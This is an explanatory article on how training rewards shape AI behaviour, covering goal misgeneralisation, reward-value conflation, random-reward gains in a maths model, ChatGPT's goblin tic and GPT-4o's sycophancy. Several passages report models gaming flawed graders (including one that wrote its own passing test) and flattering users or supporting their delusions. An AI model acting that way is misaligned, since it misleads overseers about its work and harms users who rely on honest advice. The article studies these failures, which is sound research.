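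The moved coins in CoinRun offer some support for Christiano. If reward and task differed in 2% of cases, a reward-seeking policy might have only a small advantage, but that was enough to change the CoinRun agent. But an agent that runs right keeps bumping into moved coins by accident, so training has plenty of chances to reinforce going for them, whereas training can reinforce reasoning about reward only if the agent sometimes does it.

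That makes Turner's case strong for an agent like CoinRun's, which has no concept of reward. It is weaker for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed models like these. He has since dropped his argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late in training to become a main goal, but he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement to produce an agent that cares mainly about the reward signal. A later section covers the evidence that capable agents work out how they are scored and pursue a high score.

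### When a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so an agent that concentrated on finding keys did well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

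That agent learned to pursue a means even though only the end was rewarded. People can make the same mistake when they set the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous.

*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), distinguishes the reward of a situation from its *value*. The reward is how good the situation is in itself. The value is how much reward an agent can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average, if it acts as well as possible. The notes give the example of a chess player who only cares about winning, and so gives a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Keeping the queen has no reward of its own, but it has value because it helps the player win.

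Write r for the true reward, V* for the value and r̂ for the reward the agent is actually trained on. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The constant k and the positive constant c only shift and rescale the reward, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 1, the agent is trained entirely on value, as if a chess player got points for having a queen whether or not it led to a win.

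The example has three places, which could be called a waiting room, a stepping stone and a goal. The waiting room has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave has only a small chance of succeeding at each step. When it succeeds, it arrives at the stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, M, and sends it back to the waiting room.

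Suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting room is 1% per step. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the designers give the stepping stone a reward of M/20, or 5, because it leads to the goal, and get everything else right. A full round then appears to earn 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal again.

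A much smaller mistake would have the same effect. The table shows the result for a 3% degree of conflation, with the values shifted so that the waiting room is at 0.

| Place | True reward | Value | 97% reward, 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the mixed reward, a full round earns about 1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1.9. With these numbers, any degree of conflation above about 2% is enough to make staying more rewarding than completing rounds. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst result if the goal's reward is large enough and the waiting room is hard enough to leave.

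They identify two conditions that make this possible. There must be high-reward situations that the agent can't visit often, like the goal, and high-value situations that it can visit often but whose own reward is well below average, like the stepping stone.

Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps on purpose, as with the boat's targets, but reward and value can also be conflated when a reward model learns from human choices. In Christiano's method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the model is trained as if the choice depended only on the rewards within each clip. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the model predicts no preference, but people will usually prefer the clip where the robot gets closer. The model can fit that preference only by assigning a reward to being near the treasure. Marklund and colleagues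 prove that if each clip shows a single step and people judge it partly by the value of where it ends, the model learns the value itself, apart from a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and it stayed at the top of the ladder. It could collect the learned reward there indefinitely, while finishing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a model that learns reward and value separately by assuming that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last moment.

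The theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-place example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for most real rewards. But they think the problem is much more general, and describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward model, trained on choices between transcripts from professional therapists, gives a reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because that is an early step towards recovery. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the AI keeps setting one-minute exercises instead of moving on to longer ones. The provider could correct that reward, but the AI might then settle on another early step.

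## A language model rewarded at random

The boat's score and the CoinRun agent's reward both depended on what the agent did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems and used a random number generator to decide which answers earned a reward. The rewards didn't depend on the answers, just as the timer that fed Skinner's pigeons didn't depend on their behaviour. The model's score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the researchers rewarded correct answers.

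Shao and colleagues used six kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, and trained it for 300 steps on other problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the test problems.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
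|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer in 64 tries before training | 27.1 |
| One-shot | Matching the true answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | Matching a wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

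These figures come from the first version of the paper, posted in June 2025. Shao and colleagues posted a revised version in February 2026, and its abstract repeats only the figures for random and correct rewards. In a critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote the same 21.4 for random rewards but 16.4 for format, 24.6 for incorrect answers and 24.4 for one-shot training, so the other figures have varied between releases.

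The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is easier to explain than the gain from rewarding at random. A wrong answer that wins a majority vote is often close to the right one, so rewarding it can reinforce mostly sound reasoning. To earn the reward, the model also has to produce an answer that the checker can parse.

Random rewards carry no such hints. Shao and colleagues also tried giving each answer a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, and the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a 0% chance, the score did not change, because every answer received the same reward.

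Most other models did not benefit. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more, including several of Meta's Llama 3 models and two versions of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the reward ignored correctness. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

### Programs that never ran

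Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did and the other models did not. Before the training, 65% of its answers to the test contained Python code, although it had no way to run a program. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, and correctly concluded that the distance was 3√13. The researchers call this *code reasoning*. Answers that used it were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

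Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. The format and incorrect rewards raised it to around 90% within 15 steps. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language.

More frequent use of code explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the overall score to only about 59%, which accounts for less than half of the improvement. Shao and colleagues calculate that, averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

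They also changed the habit directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they combined the format reward with a ban on code, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. The same ban did not reduce the model's gain on MATH-500 from rewarding incorrect answers, so it must have had other useful habits to strengthen. One may have been avoiding repetition, since rewarding answers that did not repeat themselves also raised its score.

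A model's habit of writing code isn't always worth strengthening. One version of OLMo 2 used code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers without code.

### How GRPO processes a coin toss

None of this explains why random rewards strengthen any particular habit, since their average update under the basic rule is zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is a detail of GRPO, the training method they used.

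For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and each gets a reward. GRPO converts the reward of answer i into an *advantage*, which measures how far it lies above or below the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose four of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 by chance. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the four have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. A positive advantage makes every token in the answer more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

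When most of the model's answers are correct, most of the answers rewarded at random are correct too, but so are most of the penalised ones. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the penalties are as large in total as the rewards. The high share of correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

In this experiment the model answered 64 problems at a time, which produced 1,024 answers. The training program split them into eight batches and updated the model after each one. By the second batch, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO therefore keeps track of the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. For each token, it tries to increase

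min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Shao and colleagues set ε, the clip width, to 0.2. The update therefore stops making a token in a rewarded answer more likely once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the round, and stops making a token in a penalised answer less likely once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. Clipping is meant to keep the model from changing too much in one round.

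### Why likely tokens have more room

Clipping makes the average update differ from zero even when the rewards are random. Suppose earlier batches have pushed a token's probability above the upper clipping limit. Clipping then stops a random high reward from raising the probability further but still lets a random low reward reduce it, so the probability falls on average. Below the lower limit, the probability rises on average because clipping blocks only the decreases.

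Clipping affects tokens differently because the limits are proportional to each token's starting probability, and some tokens can't reach their upper limit. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02, which it can't reach because no probability can exceed 1. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where clipping tends to push it back up. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, after a rise of less than half a percentage point.

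The upper limit never affects a token whose probability starts above about 0.83. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many rounds, this makes the model even more likely to write what it was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B that includes Python, which happens to correlate with correct answers. The same bias would act on a Llama model but would have no equally useful habit to strengthen.

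They tested this by training with and without clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose, as did its use of code and its test score. Without clipping, that probability stayed roughly constant, and the test score did not improve meaningfully on average over several runs.

The test is less decisive than it sounds. Two of the three ways of avoiding clipping changed the batch sizes so that the model got only one update per round, and so an eighth as many updates overall. The third removed clipping from the code, and its runs varied greatly, with some reaching high scores. Chance alone may have strengthened a useful habit in those runs.

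In the June 2025 version, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation.

### Whether the model had seen the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Qwen2.5 learned from an enormous amount of internet text, and MATH-500 problems appear online with their solutions. If the model had memorised some of them, random rewards might only have made it better at recalling the answers. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*.

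To check, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, slightly more than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues had measured on complete problems with a different prompt. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the missing text in 3.8% of cases and correctly answered 2.4% of the problems. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems word for word and correctly answered 2%.

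Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

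Results from Shao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the training data for all their models was collected, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. They suggested that the newer problems were less like anything the model had learned. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

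The completion rates are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of the test, but weaker evidence that memory produced the gain, because the clean problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They were long strings of operations on numbers, with no words to interpret and no method to choose, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might have been useless on them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about memory, that random and other uninformative rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

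Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped each question in the official chat format, which marks who is speaking, than when they gave it the bare question. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to its score on the bare questions. Shao and colleagues had found that putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler text, before each question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. Chandak and colleagues argue that any claim of improved reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

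### Whether clipping could do it

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed both explanations. They derived a limit on how much clipping can change the update and concluded that, under random rewards, the bias from clipping is too small to be a meaningful learning signal. They agreed with Shao and colleagues that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but found that greater predictability does not reliably improve its answers.

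Chen and colleagues also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, which they take as evidence that contamination is not the whole cause. The Llama result matters most, because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5 and most of their tests used MATH-500. It also seems to conflict with the failures Shao and colleagues saw, possibly because some of Chen and colleagues' models had learned from the outputs of stronger models.

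Their own explanation is that random rewards should do less damage to more accurate models, which should therefore be more likely to improve. A random reward causes harm when it reinforces a wrong answer or penalises a right one. If a model gets 14 of 16 answers right, there are only two wrong answers to reinforce, compared with eight if it gets half of them right. This explains why random rewards might not make a strong model worse, but it explains less clearly where the improvement comes from.

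Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that training on random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes hurt. Oertell and colleagues attributed the reported gains to details of the training method and the evaluation. In the programming experiment described earlier, Rad and colleagues saw almost no change when the checker gave random verdicts, though they used a smaller Qwen model that was not specialised in maths.

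### The same coin tosses, two models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of the answers was enough to predict the outcome. The researchers used two copies of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training. The earlier copy was saved at the end of the main stage, when the model had learned mostly from web pages, and the later one shortly afterwards, when it had begun a second stage on selected, more task-focused text. They scored 2.5% and 13.5% respectively on newly generated arithmetic problems.

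Mao and colleagues then trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. When they came from the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Because both copies were rewarded for the same answers, a difference in how many wrong answers happened to be rewarded could not explain why the later copy learned more. Neither copy could have memorised the problems, because the researchers had generated them themselves.

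Scores varied widely between runs. The later copy's best run on the earlier copy's answers ended at 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most runs must have gained little or lost ground. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so undirected changes could raise the average score even if they were as likely to hurt as to help.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The instruction apparently prompted the model to write in a way that was worth reinforcing, even without a problem to solve. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but does not yet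 use reliably.

They think neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains. The explanations are compatible, though. For instance, clipping could favour a memorised solution just as it favours Python.

### What the random rewards strengthened

The explanations disagree about what the model already had. It may have been a habit of writing code, a store of remembered solutions, or some skill in arithmetic that it seldom used. The reward contained no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from the model, its instructions or the training method.

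The model's future behavior depends on which explanation is right. The improvement should carry over to new problems of the same kind if training strengthened a useful way of working, but not if it strengthened recall.

It was also partly luck that the strengthened habit was a good one. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", its score rose at least as much as it had with the prompt about Python. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a flawed checker on arithmetic tasks also accepted any answer containing that word. That model ended with a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The effect of rewarding the word depended on what accompanied it.

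In the random condition, the model's answers did not affect its reward and the reward measured nothing, so there was nothing for the model to understand about either. A researcher who saw only the rising test score would probably have concluded that the reward was teaching the model mathematics. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing new training methods on several families of models and running uninformative rewards alongside them as a control. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that raised the score by 20 points would have done no better than a random one.

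## A chatbot rewarded for mentioning goblins

The random rewards given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B strengthened habits that happened to help on a maths test. OpenAI accidentally strengthened a useless habit in its commercial models by rewarding a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how ChatGPT came to fill its answers with goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly as metaphors.

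OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to add both words to the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company did not find these figures especially alarming. It doesn't give the starting frequencies, so both words may still have been rare.

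A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions. This time they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Choosing it gave the model a *system prompt*, instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language to undercut pretension.

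Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

The first rate is about 78 times the second, but that alone doesn't show that training caused the difference. A request for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins more often, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI accepted that the prompt explained part of the habit, but it suspected training because mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next.

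### What the Nerdy reward scored highly

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

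That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. A reward equally likely to go either way on each dataset would reach 16 or more about once in 75 tries. If staff had checked dozens of rewards on so few datasets, one might have stood out by luck. With hundreds of datasets, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

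Under a method such as GRPO, if the goblin answers score even slightly above the rest of their group, the update makes "goblin" more likely.

The audit doesn't show whether mentioning goblins raised the reward or whether goblins just tended to appear in answers that were playful in other ways. To find out, staff could have replaced each "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scored the answer again. In either case, the training update would make the model more likely to use the word.

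### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when staff tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, they found that the mentions had increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

Transfer is possible because a language model uses the same parameters whatever the prompt. In a simplified example, two adjustable numbers determine how likely the model is to write "goblin". One affects every answer, and the other affects only answers under the Nerdy prompt. Rewarding the word under that prompt raises both numbers. If they rise equally, then by the time goblins are four times as common as before in Nerdy answers, they are twice as common as before elsewhere. If only the shared number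 rises, both rates grow by the same factor. The parallel rises that OpenAI saw would be expected if training had mostly changed what the two conditions share.

The habit could spread to other answers and still look concentrated in Nerdy ones. If goblin mentions rose from 78 to 156 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 other answers, they would have doubled in both groups but would still be 78 times as common in Nerdy answers.

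A model that mentioned goblins only under the Nerdy prompt would have earned the same Nerdy reward as one that mentioned them everywhere, so the reward could not teach the model where OpenAI wanted the style. Similarly, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in CoinRun. Only a penalty elsewhere in training could have favoured keeping goblins to the Nerdy prompt.

### The loop into GPT-5.5

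OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

Imitation alone wouldn't make the word more common. If 1% of the examples mention goblins, a model that imitates them perfectly will mention goblins 1% of the time. Mentions increase only if something raises their share in the examples, as might happen if developers keep high-scoring answers. If answers that mention goblins were twice as likely to be kept, mentions that were rare at first would be about eight times as common after three rounds.

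Mixing answers from different prompts could have a similar effect. Suppose developers collected answers in the proportions above, with 2.5% from Nerdy, and discarded the system prompts. The mixture would mention goblins about 2.9 times as often per answer as the non-Nerdy answers alone. A model that learned from it would mention goblins at that higher rate even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how it selected the examples or whether it kept their prompts.

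The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before staff found the cause, contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Staff also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who found that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin, which a search for the word would have missed.

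### Removing the cause and forbidding the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This removed the prompt that had led to most of the mentions but did not change the model's parameters. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins, so that it would no longer strengthen the habit, and filtered creature words out of its training data to keep the habit out of the examples. These two changes address the causes, but they can only help models trained afterwards.

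For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* notes that the instruction appeared twice. The instruction can make the words less likely while it is in the prompt, but the learned tendency remains. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who want it to mention the creatures. OpenAI gave no figures on how well the instruction worked.

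Such instructions can fail. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could earn full reward by supplying its own test function, which the grader accepted as long as it ran without an error. Throughout training, the system prompt described an expert Python programmer. Afterwards, the model exploited the flaw while giving a wrong solution in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking.

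They also tried limiting the spread during training by adding a penalty when the model's answers without a system prompt become unlike those of the original model. The penalty cut reward hacking to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tested. Under the training prompt, the model solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so training had fewer chances to reward it. OpenAI could have applied a similar penalty during the Nerdy training, which changed ChatGPT's ordinary answers, though nobody has reported trying this on a model of that size.

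### How far the explanation holds up

OpenAI ran the investigation itself, using rewards and training records that outsiders can't inspect. Its evidence that the Nerdy reward scored mentions of creatures highly is fairly direct, but it inferred the transfer to other prompts from two rates that rose together. A second reward that favoured creatures under every prompt could have raised both. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare its answers under other prompts, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

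Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement, to teach small models to mention goblins under various system prompts, including the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under prompts that described a persona, a model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of its answers under the training prompt but only 0.4% under others. A habit can therefore spread through shared parameters, but it won't necessarily do so.

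The result changed when the model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. After that first stage, it mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, and the later persona training raised this to 68.0%. Across 120 trained models and four habits, a habit tended to spread further when the model's internal response to the training prompt was more similar to its internal response with no system prompt.

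This makes the reuse of training data look more important in OpenAI's case. Goblins in ordinary fine-tuning examples could have spread the habit directly and made the effects of later personality training spread more widely. But the comparison is only approximate, because every example in the experiment contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made responses with goblins somewhat more likely to score well.

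Other habits have spread less widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed graded tasks they could find. It cheated on other graded tasks, but on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading it behaved no worse than the regular model. Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt but measured cheating only on programming problems. The goblin references spread from one subject to another, perhaps because a metaphor can fit almost anywhere.

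The loop needs answers that already mention goblins, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the model first produced them or why the Nerdy reward scored them so well. It says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Reinforcement can amplify an existing inclination, as it did with Qwen's use of Python, but the origin of this one is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't report asking the model about its habit, and whether a model could answer accurately is a separate question.

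*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the habit spread without any planning by the model, through only a reward and shared parameters. It also argues that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single searchable noun. A bias in formatting or in how often a model calls a tool would be much harder to spot, so the essay suggests that rewarded habits often spread unnoticed. That is plausible, but one conspicuous case can't show how common the unnoticed ones are. The essay also describes the fix as merely asking the model nicely, which leaves out the changes to the reward and the data.

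Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those changes worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of such habits in the newest models.

### The update that flattered users

A year before the goblin report, a biased reward had taught ChatGPT a more serious habit: *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It appeared in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

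The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

A small change in weighting can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.6 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.04 lower overall, so training discourages it. At 30%, it scores 0.04 higher, so training encourages it.

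The chatbot may have been rewarded for mentioning goblins only because the mentions appeared in playful answers, whereas people often approve of flattery itself. Wu, Li and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave this advice.

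This also made the flattery harder to catch. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company's usual measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trials share the bias of the reward they are supposed to check. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

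OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, as it later did with the goblins. It rewrote the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, whose parameters the update had not changed. It couldn't remove the goblins from GPT-5.5 this way because goblins were already in that model's training data.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the flattery, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. According to Mint's *Explained*, the company added four, including Nerdy, after many users found GPT-5 flat.

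## Whether models can say what training taught them

OpenAI found the goblin habit by counting words in ChatGPT's answers. Asking the model about its habits would have taken less work, and could also reveal habits that nobody knows to search for. But asking works only if the model understands itself in the fourth sense and knows what it has learned to do.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could often describe it when asked. The examples never described the behaviour, and nobody had trained the models to report on themselves.

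Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller but certain payments. A second learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The researchers trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed.

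Afterwards, the gambling model described its preference correctly every time, and in 85% of its answers the coding model described its code as insecure. The word-game model revealed its target word in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". All these models had learned by imitation, not reinforcement.

A model can describe its own disposition correctly without having observed it. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a single vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals, and got almost the same self-descriptions. This suggests that training may simply push everything the model writes towards risk. The model would then choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without either depending on the other.

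One way to test this would be to ask the gambling model what somebody else would prefer. If that answer also shifted towards risk, the first answer would not be specifically about the model. Bozoukov and colleagues instead applied the vector from one task to questions about the other. The coding vector produced the gambling self-description in only about 10% of answers, and the gambling vector produced the coding one in about 20%. The models had therefore not just become more likely to report any behaviour they were asked about, but this result does not rule out the simpler explanation.

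*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after further training realigned them. The prompts contained no examples of the models' behaviour, so the models could not have inferred the change from the conversation. But the descriptions may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that has learned to give alarming answers may also give one when asked about itself.

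### After reinforcement

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) compared imitation and reinforcement. Both methods taught the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For imitation, Agarwal took the model's own recipes, swapped each banned ingredient for a substitute, and trained the model on the results. For reinforcement, Agarwal used GRPO with a reward equal to the share of the five banned ingredients that a recipe left out.

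Agarwal expected reinforcement to make the model better at stating the rule, reasoning that the model would have to infer why it was being rewarded. The training update does not require this inference, and the prediction failed.

| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out all five ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients named as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
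| Named at least one when asked what a professional chef would use | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The last row suggests that the models had not simply failed to learn about themselves. A model has to write "butter" to report that it avoids butter, and the reward had made that word less likely in sentences about anyone, including the model. A fairer test would let the model report the rule without writing the avoided words, for instance by choosing from a numbered list.

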